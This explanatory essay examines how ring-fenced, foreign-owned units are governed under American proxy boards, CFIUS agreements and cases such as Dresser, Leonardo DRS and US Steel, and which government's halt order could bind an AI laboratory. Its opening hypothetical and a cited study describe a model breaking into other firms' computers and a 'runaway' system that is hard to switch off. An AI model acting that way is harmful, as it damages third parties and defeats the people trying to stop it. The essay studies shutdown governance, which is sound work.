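# Ring-fenced local units under one government's control, from American proxy boards to Project Texas, and whose halt order would bind an AI unit

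## What a ring-fenced unit is, and why two halt orders could collide

A ring-fenced unit is a part of a multinational company that one government supervises and that is kept separate from the rest of the company by rules on ownership rights, staff, data and technology. Suppose an American company owns an AI laboratory near London that is ring-fenced under British supervision. The American government orders the company to stop running its newest model everywhere, because the model has been breaking into other firms' computers. The British government, whose hospitals depend on the same model, orders the laboratory to keep it running. The laboratory's director receives both orders but can obey only one.

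In this example, Britain is the host state, where the ring-fenced unit operates, and the United States is the home state, whose law governs the parent company. The American letter is a halt order, meaning a government's binding instruction to stop an activity such as training or running an AI model. The roles could be reversed, with Britain demanding the stop and the United States wanting the model to keep running. Even two orders to stop can conflict, if one government wants the laboratory to erase the model and the other wants it kept as evidence.

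Lawmakers in both countries have proposed powers to give such orders. Under a clause that Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted for Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a minister could receive "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency" (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). An MP with a shutdown amendment to the same bill told the Commons in June 2026 that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre", according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026). The government rejected the idea in September because blocking a model in Britain would not stop anyone developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). In Washington, members of both parties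 introduced a bill in July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it judged capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left unclear who would give the order, what it would switch off and when it would be justified.

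Two governments have already given one company opposite orders, in a dispute over gas compressors that *Dresser Industries* (Appleton, 1984) describes. Dresser (France), a French manufacturer ultimately owned by Dresser Industries of Dallas, had agreed to supply 21 compressors for a pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. President Reagan restricted American sales of pipeline equipment in December 1981, after the Polish authorities imposed martial law. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to foreign firms that built equipment under American licences. President Mitterrand then decided to force Dresser's French subsidiary to ship, despite protests from the French opposition, as The Christian Science Monitor's *US readies pipeline penalties* reported. The company held the cargo back for three days while diplomats looked for a solution, according to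 a contemporary news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. On 26 August three compressors left for Riga on a Soviet ship. Two hours later the US Department of Commerce asked for an order cutting Dresser (France) off from American exports, and got it the same day.

### Where a state's power over the unit comes from

The most familiar source is territory. According to a Lumen Learning textbook, a state can make and enforce law inside its own borders. The people and machines of a foreign-owned unit are inside some state's borders. France had this power over Dresser (France), whose employees faced civil and criminal penalties if they refused to deliver.

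States also extend their territorial jurisdiction to acts abroad that have a direct impact at home. That argument was weak in 1982. Appleton points out that the United States would have had to show substantial harm to itself as a direct and foreseeable result of European firms selling compressors to the Soviet Union. The argument is easier to make about software that people use, or that can do damage, an ocean away from the computers it runs on. In October 2026 the British government added a clause to the cyber bill. Smith (2026), a critic of the clause, says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it could bring a developer anywhere in the world within the government's reach if, say, a British energy company used its model, and that the government could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions for refusal. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance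 protections against AI cyber threats* reports a more modest official aim, which is to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation to follow. The bill was still before Parliament in late November, when the Commons considered the Lords' amendments, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

Nationality is the second source. A state may regulate its own nationals wherever they are. This works well enough for people, whose nationality is usually clear, but badly for companies. Appleton lists four tests lawyers have proposed for a company's nationality: where it is incorporated, where it has its main office, who owns and controls it, and where it does most of its business. Dresser (France) was incorporated in France and had its factory there, but it belonged almost entirely to a Liechtenstein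 company, which belonged to Dresser Industries, a Delaware corporation. The Reagan administration argued that ownership and control should determine its nationality, while Dresser argued for incorporation.

Neither side had settled law behind it. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice weighed a company's links to Canada against its links to Belgium and held that no absolute test had found general acceptance. In the same year as the pipeline dispute, the US Supreme Court treated a Japanese firm's wholly owned subsidiary as an American company because it was incorporated in New York. That was awkward for the administration, which was then denying that incorporation made Dresser's subsidiary French. In September 1982 a Dutch court considered the principle that a state may act abroad to protect its own security, and held that the United States could not use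 it against American-owned subsidiaries unless national security or the national credit was at stake. A government that halts an AI model will nearly always say that national security is at stake, so the Dutch limit might protect an AI unit less than it protected a seller of pipeline parts.

American judges refused to suspend the penalties on Dresser but never ruled on whether the United States had jurisdiction over the French company. The administration lifted the ban in November 1982, which ended the case.

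The administration's further argument may matter most for AI. Dresser (France) built its compressors with technology it had licensed from its parent in 1976. The government's lawyers said that a licence does not transfer ownership, so American power over the technology lasted as long as the licence did. Appleton found little legal authority for either side but thought the American position might have merit. A British laboratory that runs its American parent's model under licence would be in much the same position as Dresser (France). The reach of current American policy is also uncertain. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the administration had not published its framework for releasing advanced models, and that outsiders could not tell whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

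The last source is consent. A company that wants permission to buy or run a business can promise things that no general law requires of it. A contract in which it accepts limits and supervision so that a government will tolerate its foreign ownership is called a mitigation agreement. Such a contract can cover matters that are awkward to control through territorial authority, such as how a parent company on another continent votes its shares. Dresser's lawyers complained in 1982 that the United States lacked this kind of consent. They argued that it had never before tried to control foreign-made products of American technology that had already left the country, where the recipient had not agreed to obey later controls. However, a mitigation agreement binds only its signatories, and only to its terms.

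All three can apply at once, each to a different state. The parent company could be in the United States and the laboratory's computers in Norway. The company could also have promised Britain, when it bought the British firm that first built the model, to keep the model available to British hospitals for ten years. Norway would have power over the machines because they are on its territory, the United States would have power over the company because it is American, and Britain would have power because the company signed the agreement. If Norway ordered the machines off after a security incident, and Washington ordered the company to keep them on for American agencies, the company would have to disobey one of them and might also break its promise to Britain.

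### Whom an order binds, and who can carry it out

Whom an order binds is a separate question from who can carry it out or frustrate it. A party bound by an order has a duty to obey it and usually faces a penalty for refusing. Carrying out or frustrating the order requires control over whatever makes the activity stop or continue. American courts already distinguish the two questions. The National Law Review reproduces a list of factors that they weigh before applying American law to conduct abroad. One factor is whether a party would face conflicting requirements from two countries, and another, listed separately, is whether the court can make its order effective.

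Dresser (France) was arguably bound by both the American and the French orders. Its lawyers argued that a company should not suffer for what another government has compelled it to do. The administration replied that the company had not tried hard enough to escape the French order and had encouraged the French government to issue it. A unit subject to two governments may prefer to obey one of them.

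The facts about each government's ability to enforce its order were clearer. The compressors, the workers and the port were in France, and once the ship had sailed Washington could punish the company but could not bring the cargo back. It cut off future supply by revoking the company's American export licences, then twelve days later narrowed the measure to oil and gas goods. French, British, Italian and German companies all defied the ban, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The president of the Dresser Compressor Group, to which the French firm belonged, could perhaps have stopped the shipment from inside. The president had the authority to tell the firm whether to obey the French order, and chose to disregard the American controls. Dresser (France) was an ordinary subsidiary and was not ring-fenced. Ring-fencing is largely an attempt to take that kind of choice away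 from the parent company.

For an AI unit, ability consists of several things, and different people may hold them:

- Board votes. Whoever votes the shares chooses the directors, and the directors can dismiss a manager who obeys the wrong government.
- Staff, meaning above all the few people with the passwords and the knowledge to stop a model or restart it. They live somewhere, and the police there can arrest them.
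- Premises. The host state can send officers into a building. Cutting its electricity is less certain: in two recent American events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, report.
- Money. A parent that pays the wages and the electricity bill can stop paying.
- Software updates. If the unit relies on its parent for security fixes or for the system that checks users' log-ins, the parent may be able to disable it from abroad without touching a machine.
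- Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has a copy and enough computers can run it, and running a model takes far less computing power than training it.
- Chips. A state that controls the export of AI processors can withhold new ones and spare parts, much as Washington did with Dresser's supplies. The chips already in the building are a different matter.

Colgan and colleagues, who consider only the United States, show how widely these things can be spread even when one government is involved. The developer can shut down a model, but not copies on infrastructure it does not control. The data centre's operator can close the site, and the utility can cut the grid connection. In one of their scenarios, a firm licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines, so the developer has contractual rights over what the firm may sell but no operational control.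 They conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power to a runaway system quickly, and they criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. A second government giving the opposite order would make this harder.

### The supervising bodies, and why they accept a fence

On the American side, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) supervises foreign-owned companies that do classified work, in some cases through proxy agreements, under which approved US citizens exercise almost all of the owner's voting rights. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases for security risks. TikTok offered CFIUS Project Texas, a plan to wall off TikTok's American business. Monitoring agencies are the departments that supervise, on the committee's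 behalf, whether a company keeps its promises. The Department of Commerce, Dresser's opponent in 1982, administers export controls.

The British government can make a final order, which sets binding conditions on an acquisition, prohibits it or unwinds it (*Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021*, 2022). The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, leads on AI safety.

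All of these governments could ban a foreign owner or make it sell, but they often prefer a ring-fenced unit because they want what the business provides. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* outlines how this works for defence firms. The foreign shareholder keeps its investment, and a company under a proxy agreement can compete for classified contracts without restriction. A ban would deprive the armed forces of a supplier. A forced sale needs a buyer that has enough money and that the government doesn't also object to.

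With AI the host state may have even less choice. Smith writes that Britain has no domestic developer of general-purpose models and depends on American and Chinese ones. He cites research finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union. Smith uses these figures to argue against new regulation, but the dependence also explains why a government would rather supervise a foreign laboratory than expel it. Expulsion would leave Britain with no staff to question and no machines to inspect, and the parent could still build the same model elsewhere, which was the Cabinet Office's objection to a kill switch. Supervision takes continuing work. DCSA reviews each proxy company's compliance every year and requires the company to have the structure and finances to operate independently of its foreign shareholder.

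## Proxy boards and special security agreements in American defence contracting

Proxy agreements are different from the agreements that CFIUS makes with foreign buyers. CFIUS can review a purchase whether or not the business does classified work, while DCSA's agreements are only for companies that hold or want classified contracts. When a foreign firm buys a company that already does classified work, CFIUS and DCSA both review the deal. Under the federal industrial security rule (32 CFR Part 117), the two reviews run in parallel but are separate and have different timetables. If DCSA and the parties cannot agree on safeguards, DCSA may recommend that CFIUS open a full investigation.

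An agreement with CFIUS does not substitute for one with DCSA. Leonardo DRS's *Form 8-K* (2025) contains the full proxy agreement of an Italian-owned defence manufacturer in Virginia. Under the proxy agreement, a sister company with only a CFIUS agreement still counts as part of the foreign group.

DCSA tests for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to determine whether a company may hold classified contracts without safeguards. A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could give someone unauthorised access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. A parent that could order its American subsidiary to halt work on radars would therefore meet the test even if it never saw classified information. Once DCSA has found FOCI, however, the rule makes protecting classified information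 the primary consideration, ahead of keeping the work going.

DCSA also considers whether the owner's country has a record of spying on American targets, whether a foreign government owns part of the company, and how sensitive the information is. The company must notify DCSA when it begins takeover talks with a foreign buyer, and must submit a plan to address the foreign influence. A new applicant gets no clearance (permission to handle classified information) until the safeguards are in place. A company that already has clearance may keep it while it negotiates the safeguards in good faith, as long as no classified information appears to be at risk.

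### From a board resolution to a voting trust

The rule describes five instruments for dealing with foreign ownership, and the choice depends mainly on how much power the owner's shares carry. The lightest is a board resolution, for an owner whose shares do not entitle it to a board seat. DCSA gives the example of a British citizen with 10% of the votes. The directors name the shareholder in a formal resolution, certify that the company can keep classified information from that person or entity, and confirm every year that the arrangement still works. The board's membership does not change, and the owner keeps its ordinary rights.

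A security control agreement is for an owner that is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company, such as a Danish corporation with 25% of the votes. The owner keeps its seat, but the company must have at least one outside director, a US citizen with a security clearance and no previous connection to the company or its owner. The agreement does not limit the kinds of secrets the company may handle.

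If the foreign owner effectively owns or controls the company, DCSA can accept a special security agreement. The owner keeps a direct voice in running the business and seats on the board, but not a majority. DCSA's outline has three outside directors, one or two company officers with clearances, and one or two inside directors who represent the owner and have no clearance. Two officers and two inside directors would together outnumber the outside directors, so a chief executive who sided with the parent could decide a vote.

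A company with a special security agreement may also have to wait for the government to determine that access is consistent with the national interest before it sees top secret material, codes or certain nuclear and intelligence information. The agency that controls the information can refuse, as the National Security Agency can for codes, though some companies are exempt from this step. The agreement need not confine a company to minor contracts. BAE Systems, Inc., the American arm of the British arms manufacturer BAE Systems plc, has one that allows it to supply the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, according to a June 2024 statement by BAE Systems. The statement also says that the American company's outside directors help to oversee compliance with security and export rules.

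A proxy agreement takes much more control away from the owner. Approved US citizens, called proxy holders, vote the owner's shares and all sit on the board. A voting trust is almost identical, except that the owner also transfers legal title to the shares to the trustees. Under either arrangement the owner is a beneficiary, entitled to the financial returns but with little say in the business. In exchange, the company avoids the extra step for top secret work. DCSA can later demand a different instrument if the ownership, the company's debts or the threat from foreign intelligence services changes.

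The qualifications for directors show how much of the company each instrument shields from the foreign owner. Proxy holders must be able to ensure that the owner is insulated from the company as a whole. Outside directors under a special security agreement need only ensure that the owner is separated from the company's classified work. A parent with a special security agreement could therefore press for a halt to an unclassified product as an ordinary business matter, through its own directors on the board. If the company were an AI developer that sold mostly to the public, the parent could do this for most of its work.

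### Committees, plans and visits

Every instrument stricter than a board resolution requires the board to have a permanent Government Security Committee. Its members are the proxy holders, trustees or outside directors, along with the directors who are also company officers and hold security clearances. They must ensure that the company protects classified information and that any violations are investigated and reported. Their chief adviser is the facility security officer, whom management cannot replace without the committee chair's agreement.

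The company also writes plans for DCSA to approve. A technology control plan sets out how the company will keep employees and visitors who are not US citizens away from information they are not allowed to see, for instance through special badges, escorts and separate work areas. An electronic communications plan separates the company's networks from its parent's. It includes a diagram of any networks they share and covers firewalls, email servers, maintenance and remote administration. A parent that runs its subsidiary's servers from abroad could carry out a halt order by switching them off. Leonardo DRS must also ensure that nobody in the Italian group uses electronic communications, including telephone calls, to influence the business in a way that could harm classified contracts.

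A proxy holder must approve in advance every business visit between DRS staff and the Italian group, including meetings at other locations. Employees may meet socially without permission but must file a written report afterwards. The two sides generally cannot share employees or offices unless DCSA approves.

For DCSA's annual review, officials meet the committee, and the company submits a report that must describe every breach, even accidental ones. DCSA relies heavily on this self-reporting, although it can also inspect the records of visits and communications.

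Proxy agreements and special security agreements normally expire after five years. The current DRS agreement took effect on 1 March 2025. If the parties have not signed a replacement after five years, it continues for 30 days at a time until they do. Only DCSA can terminate it. The owner and the company can petition for termination, but DCSA can refuse. Leonardo therefore cannot regain its votes by letting the agreement run out. DRS also operated under an interim version of the agreement for four years before the government approved the current one.

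### Who controls Leonardo DRS

DRS makes military sensors and battlefield computers, and supplies electric propulsion for the US Navy's Columbia-class missile submarines. It had about 7,300 employees at the end of 2025 and earned 80% of that year's revenue from the US government, according to Leonardo DRS's annual report (*Form 10-K*). Leonardo S.p.A., the Italian defence group, held 71.38% of the company at the start of December 2026, according to Analisi Difesa's *Leonardo DRS completa l'acquisizione di Raft* (2026). It holds the shares through an American subsidiary, Leonardo US Holding. The Italian finance ministry owns about 30% of Leonardo S.p.A., so the Italian government could press the parent as a shareholder as well as through the law.

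The proxy agreement was still in force in April 2026, when Leonardo DRS published its *Proxy Statement* (2026). (Every listed American company sends shareholders a "proxy statement" before they vote, whether or not it has a proxy agreement.) Five of the nine directors are proxy holders, including George Casey, a retired general, and Frances Townsend, who chairs the board. The other four are the chief executive and three people whom the proxy holders choose from candidates that Leonardo US Holding proposes.

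Leonardo US Holding also picks the proxy holders, but a new one cannot take office until DCSA approves. The owner can dismiss a proxy holder for gross negligence or wilful misconduct after notifying DCSA, or for violating the agreement if DCSA consents, but not for making a decision it dislikes.

The proxy holders have "sole and absolute discretion" over how to vote the Italian shares, except on a short list of reserved matters. They must not take instructions from the owner, and must tell DCSA at once about any improper attempt to influence them. The agreement requires them to act first in the US national interest and then, where consistent with it, in the interests of the company and its shareholder.

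If the Italian government ordered Leonardo to stop DRS from delivering submarine motors, and Washington wanted the deliveries to continue, Italian law could bind Leonardo. The Italian state is not a party to the proxy agreement, but Leonardo is, and it has given up the votes it would need to carry out the order. If Leonardo passed the order on, the proxy holders would have to refuse and report it. The deliveries would probably continue, and Leonardo might face penalties in Italy for not stopping them, even though the proxy agreement barred it from doing so.

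Suppose Washington wanted DRS to pause production and Rome wanted deliveries to continue. A pause is not a reserved matter, so the proxy holders could order one without asking Leonardo. They have a majority on the board and can remove any of the other four directors after consulting Leonardo US Holding. However, the proxy holders are not government employees, and nothing in the agreement obliges them to stop work whenever the Department of Defense asks. They would have to decide for themselves that a pause served the national interest, and weigh the harm to the company and its shareholders. The department could press them hard, because it has the final word on what the agreement means and is by far the company's largest source of revenue.

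### The decisions that still need the owner

DCSA lists five matters on which proxy holders must obtain the foreign owner's approval. The same five are only examples in the federal rule, so the parties can agree on different terms. DRS's agreement adapts all five.

| Reserved matter | Terms at Leonardo DRS | Consequence for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the company's assets or a substantial part of them | Outside ordinary business, the owner must approve any sale worth more than 2% of the previous year's revenue, and further sales once the year's total passes 5% | The proxy holders can idle a large factory but cannot sell it |
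| Pledging or mortgaging the company's shares | The owner must approve borrowing that would take debt above the target in the company's operating plan | DRS might be unable to borrow enough to survive a long pause |
| Merger, consolidation or reorganisation | The owner must approve, except for small deals and those among wholly owned subsidiaries | The proxy holders cannot merge DRS into a company that is willing to continue the work |
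| Dissolving the company | The owner must approve | The proxy holders cannot close DRS for good |
| Filing for bankruptcy | The owner must approve | If a pause ruins DRS, the proxy holders cannot seek protection from its creditors on their own |

The proxy holders can therefore start a pause alone, but the owner may influence how long it lasts. DRS would still have to pay wages and suppliers while its factories stood idle. When the cash ran out, the proxy holders would need Leonardo's agreement to borrow heavily or file for bankruptcy. Leonardo could refuse until they restarted production. Resisting a halt this way would be slow and would damage Leonardo's own investment.

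DRS's agreement also requires the owner to approve sales and licences of defence patents outside the normal course of business, and its percentage limits apply to purchases as well as sales. In July 2026, DRS agreed to buy Raft, a software company, for about $450 million, partly to expand its work in artificial intelligence (De Pieri, 2026, *Leonardo si espande negli Usa puntando su software e IA*). DRS's revenue in 2025 was about $3.65 billion, so a 2% limit would be $73 million. The Raft purchase was roughly six times that, so the agreement required the proxy holders to get Leonardo US Holding's written approval. The purchase closed on 1 December 2026. The proxy agreement's security measures apply to a new subsidiary as soon as DRS acquires it, so the owner's consent helped to bring an AI business under a board that the owner does not control.

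At DRS, the reserved matters may give the owner more than a set of vetoes. Another clause obliges the proxy holders, on Leonardo US Holding's written request, to take the steps needed to approve any of the reserved actions, "as required under applicable agreements and policies". Those actions include dissolution, so on a literal reading the owner could demand the company's permanent closure even though it cannot order a one-week pause.

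The clause probably would not work that way in a crisis. The proxy holders must act in the US national interest on all matters, and shutting down a supplier of submarine motors on instructions from Rome would be hard to reconcile with that duty. The Department of Defense would settle the dispute over interpretation, and it would be unlikely to rule against its own supply of motors. Dissolving a company also takes time, which the government could use to move the contracts elsewhere. Still, a government that wanted a unit to keep running would be safer with an agreement that let the owner veto a closure but not demand one.

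### What else the parent can withhold

A proxy company has to be financially independent, so its parent lacks the simplest way to control it, which is to cut off its funds. DRS sells shares on the Nasdaq and earns its own revenue. It pays its parent dividends, which the proxy holders can suspend after consulting the parent. The proxy holders must protect the parent's legitimate economic interests, so they could not easily withhold dividends just to punish the parent.

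A separate cooperation agreement of June 2025 gives Leonardo some financial influence over DRS. DRS needs Leonardo US Holding's consent to create new classes of shares, leave or join a stock exchange, change its auditor or make material changes to its accounting policies. These rights and the limit on borrowing narrow the ways DRS could raise money in an emergency, but none of these rights lets Leonardo stop a production line.

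The group's companies also provide services to one another under a plan that DCSA has approved. DRS bought only $7 million of goods and services from the rest of the group in 2025, about 0.2% of its revenue. If Leonardo stopped supplying it, the effect would probably be small, although a cheap component can delay an expensive system if nobody else makes it. Leonardo also licenses its name to DRS. Losing that licence would be inconvenient, but DRS could operate under another name.

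Licensed technology could give the parent more leverage. The proxy agreement does not prohibit DRS from using its parent's technology on classified contracts, but DRS must notify the government customer, which can then decide whether the dependence is acceptable. DRS has limited exposure because it develops much of its own technology. It spent $129 million of its own money on research and development in 2025, and reports that its business does not depend materially on any single patent. An AI subsidiary that only ran its parent's model would be much more exposed, because American proxy holders could control every vote on its board and still need the parent for the next version of the model.

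### What the government can do after a breach

If DRS or its owner seriously breaches the proxy agreement, the US government has four remedies:

- It can transfer the company's classified contracts to another qualified firm, at DRS's expense.
- It can terminate those contracts and refuse to award new ones.
- It can revoke the company's clearance.
- It can suspend or bar the company from all federal contracts.

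Prosecutors can also bring charges if someone has broken the criminal law, for example by disclosing secrets.

These are severe penalties for a company that gets four-fifths of its revenue from the government, and the threat of them would probably make DRS obey most requests. But none of them gives the government a general power to order DRS to stop work. If DRS lost its clearance and all its federal contracts, it could still make equipment for commercial customers and foreign governments, as far as export controls and other laws allowed. To shut the factories, the US government would need some other legal authority, most likely one based on their being in American territory.

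The remedies also do not guarantee that work will continue. If DRS stopped making submarine motors in breach of the agreement, cancelling its contract would not restore the supply. Transferring the contract to another firm comes closest to a continuity duty, meaning a condition that obliges a unit to keep a capability running. But the new contractor would need the right machines and engineers, which the transfer would not include.

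The Department of Defense has also reserved the right to impose safeguards that the agreement does not mention. It could make DRS disconnect a network or move out of a building if necessary to keep classified or export-controlled information from the Italian group. The federal rule goes somewhat further and lets the government impose restrictions to protect the performance of classified contracts. Neither power fits the AI emergency described at the beginning, in which a model breaks into other firms' computers. If no foreigner had gained access to secrets and the classified work was going well, DCSA would have little basis for ordering the model to be shut down.

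The Department of Defense may soon apply FOCI rules to many more companies. *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner*, a briefing by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes a proposed rule that would cover contractors without clearances for the first time. Any company with a defence contract or subcontract worth more than $5 million would have to disclose its owners to DCSA and deal with foreign influence. This could include a foreign-owned AI developer that sold the department an unclassified service. Officials would enforce the rule by withholding new contracts and extensions, which would not affect a developer that did no defence work.

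## National security agreements with CFIUS and the US Steel golden share

CFIUS gets its power over a company from a foreign purchase or investment, and does not need a government contract to act. The committee works under section 721 of the Defense Production Act (50 U.S.C. 4565). The Treasury chairs it, and nine departments and presidential offices sit on it, including Defense, Justice and Commerce. If a deal worries the committee but seems acceptable with safeguards, it can make a national security agreement with the companies, which is a mitigation agreement enforceable under section 721.

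### What the committee can review

Section 721 applies only to a "covered transaction". The main kind is a merger, acquisition or takeover that could give a foreigner control of an American business. The law, as posted on congress.wiki, defines control broadly as the power to decide important matters affecting a company, directly or indirectly, "whether exercised or not exercised". In 2018 Congress extended the section to cover some smaller investments in sensitive businesses, and purchases of property near places such as military bases.

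Many AI laboratories fall outside this definition. CFIUS has no power over a laboratory with only American owners, however dangerous its model is, or over an American company's laboratory abroad, such as the British one in the opening example. A foreign developer that set up a laboratory in California without buying a business would generally be exempt too, if the site wasn't near a military base. If an American developer sold a large stake to a foreign investor, CFIUS could review that investment.

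Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary, but some are mandatory. CFIUS can review a deal that nobody reported, even after the sale, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that this power never expires. In 2025 CFIUS identified thousands of possible unreported deals, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine cases, according to its annual report, released in August 2026. Companies that file and get clearance receive a "safe harbor", meaning that neither CFIUS nor the President will normally review the deal again.

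A review takes up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45. CFIUS may then refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The President can prohibit the deal or, if it has already closed, make the buyer sell. To do either, the President must find credible evidence that the foreign buyer might threaten national security and conclude that most other laws offer too little protection. The President prohibited two of the deals that companies reported in 2025.

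These powers are a poor substitute for a halt order. Section 721 lets the President "suspend or prohibit" a transaction, which is different from stopping what the business does. A forced sale changes who owns an AI laboratory, but the model could keep running during and after the sale. The full process can take 105 days, and in 2025 lapses in government funding stopped the clock for more than 120 days in total. CFIUS can act sooner by imposing temporary conditions during a review, as it did in two of the cases filed that year.

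Any condition must also address a risk that arises from the foreign deal. A model that breaks into other firms' computers because of how its developers trained it would be just as dangerous with an American owner, so CFIUS would struggle to justify shutting it down for that reason. CFIUS could much more easily justify a condition that addresses the risk of the foreign owner closing the laboratory or moving it abroad.

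### How an agreement comes about

The committee first analyses the risk, then tells the companies its concerns and proposes terms. The companies often ask to withdraw their filing at this point, to gain time to consider. Companies withdrew 61 filings in 2025 and submitted new ones in 51 of those cases. In seven others they abandoned the deal, either because CFIUS could find no adequate safeguards or because they rejected the ones it proposed.

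Section 721 allows CFIUS to impose conditions as well as negotiate them, and the President can block a deal if talks fail. Companies know this, so their consent to a national security agreement is real but given under pressure. CFIUS cleared 15 of the deals filed in 2025, about 7%, after making mitigation agreements.

Many of the usual terms resemble those that DCSA uses for defence contractors, including separate computer networks, advance approval for foreign visitors, and proxy agreements. Others protect continuity, and may require a company to keep certain facilities and operations in the United States, assure the government of supplies for a set period, or give the government special rights if it decides to leave a line of business. British ministers impose similar continuity duties under their own investment law. TikTok's draft agreement, by contrast, had a clause providing for a temporary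 stop.

The Treasury and at least one other department monitor each new agreement. They receive regular reports and can inspect premises and require outside audits. Like DCSA, they rely partly on companies to report their own violations. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions, down from 242 a year earlier, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Officials made 40 site visits during the year, about half as many as in 2024.

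### Penalties for breaking an agreement

If a company breaks its agreement, CFIUS can fine it, negotiate a plan to repair the damage, or require it to report future deals for up to five years. After a material breach, CFIUS can also withdraw the deal's safe harbor and review the deal again, which could end with the President ordering a sale. An injunction may be the most useful remedy for a government that needs a unit to keep running, because a judge can order the company to resume work.

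The largest CFIUS fine so far is the $60 million that T-Mobile US agreed to pay. T-Mobile, which the German company Deutsche Telekom controls, signed a national security agreement in 2018 to get approval for its merger with Sprint. According to CFIUS's published list of penalties, T-Mobile failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data between August 2020 and June 2021, and was slow to report some incidents. CFIUS concluded that this had harmed national security. According to the law firm Hunton, CFIUS disclosed the fine on 14 August 2024, more than three years after the last violation.

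Two smaller cases from 2024 bear more closely on halt orders. In one, a company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left it without a security director and its government security committee unable to function. The company paid $8.5 million, but only after its owners had used the votes they kept to dismantle the safeguards. Leonardo could not do the same at DRS without persuading the proxy holders.

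In the other case, the companies had promised to transfer sensitive assets to a protected subsidiary when the purchase closed, but did not do so properly. The foreign buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary, and the penalty was $18 million, part of which CFIUS could waive. An AI agreement could fail in the same way if the parent promised that a ring-fenced unit would hold the only copy of the model weights but kept another copy.

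The list describes nine penalties since 2018, totaling about $91 million, two-thirds of it from T-Mobile. It may be incomplete, since it has four penalties for 2024 and Daly, Brooks and Coyle (2025) count five in *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report*. The latest annual report discloses no fines for 2025, but Pillsbury warns that this does not mean there were none.

Future fines could be much larger. In 2024 a buyer that had sent CFIUS forged documents and made five false statements paid $1.25 million, the maximum at $250,000 per statement. At the end of that year the Treasury raised the ceiling to $5 million per violation. For breaches of a mitigation agreement, the ceiling is the value of the deal or of the offender's stake in the business, if either is more than $5 million. A large AI developer that bought a laboratory might regard a $5 million fine as a minor expense, but not a fine equal to the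 purchase price.

### The policy against open-ended agreements

In its America First Investment Policy of February 2025, the Trump administration promised to stop using complex, open-ended mitigation agreements for investors from countries it considers foreign adversaries. More generally, it called for agreements to consist of "concrete actions that companies can complete within a specific time", as quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman.

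Agreements have become rarer, but the decline began before the policy existed. According to the law firm Dechert's *CFIUS Annual Report 2026* (2026), CFIUS cleared about 14% of notified deals with mitigation in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 8% in 2024. The 2025 figure was almost the same as in 2024. CFIUS has not released companies from old agreements any faster either, ending 25 in 2024 and 23 in 2025.

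The policy would be hard to apply to a ring-fenced AI unit, because keeping a foreign parent out of a laboratory's networks takes supervision for as long as the parent owns the laboratory. Selling a building near a naval base, by contrast, can be completed by a set date. An administration that disliked permanent supervision would have to choose between accepting the risk and blocking the purchase.

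However, the same administration soon made an agreement with much longer and wider obligations than most.

### What the President can veto at US Steel

Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, notified CFIUS in March 2024 that it planned to buy US Steel. President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April, and on 13 June his order *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation by Nippon Steel* made Biden's prohibition conditional. The order forbids the purchase unless the companies sign a national security agreement and continue to comply with it. On this wording, a later breach could revive the prohibition.

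Nippon Steel completed its purchase of US Steel on 18 June for more than $14 billion, making it a wholly owned subsidiary, and promised to invest about $11 billion in it by 2028. The US government received one preferred share, the golden share, which lets it appoint one director. David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official, told S&P Global (2025) that the share seemed to be mainly a "hook to get the director" and that he knew of no other case in which a company had issued stock to the government in this way.

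The vetoes are in the company's charter, which Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces. US Steel needs written consent to do any of the following:

- close, idle or sell the Granite City plant in Illinois before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035, apart from "temporary idling" or in response to events beyond its control;
- reduce or delay the promised investments;
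- make material changes to where it gets its raw materials and steel, unless they are meant to benefit the company or its customers;
- cut employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030;
- sell steel on the open market at an average price below 85% of a published index over six months;
- buy a significant American competitor of itself or its suppliers;
- take direct financial help from the Japanese government, with exceptions for commercial loans and research in Japan;
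- ignore the monitoring agencies' recommendations on trade actions;
- change its name, move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or move its legal home outside the United States;
- amend the charter, except as the national security agreement allows.

Any act that requires consent is "null and void" without it. Eight of the ten vetoes have no expiry date, which is hard to reconcile with a policy against open-ended obligations. But only the policy's general preference applied, because Japan is not a foreign adversary.

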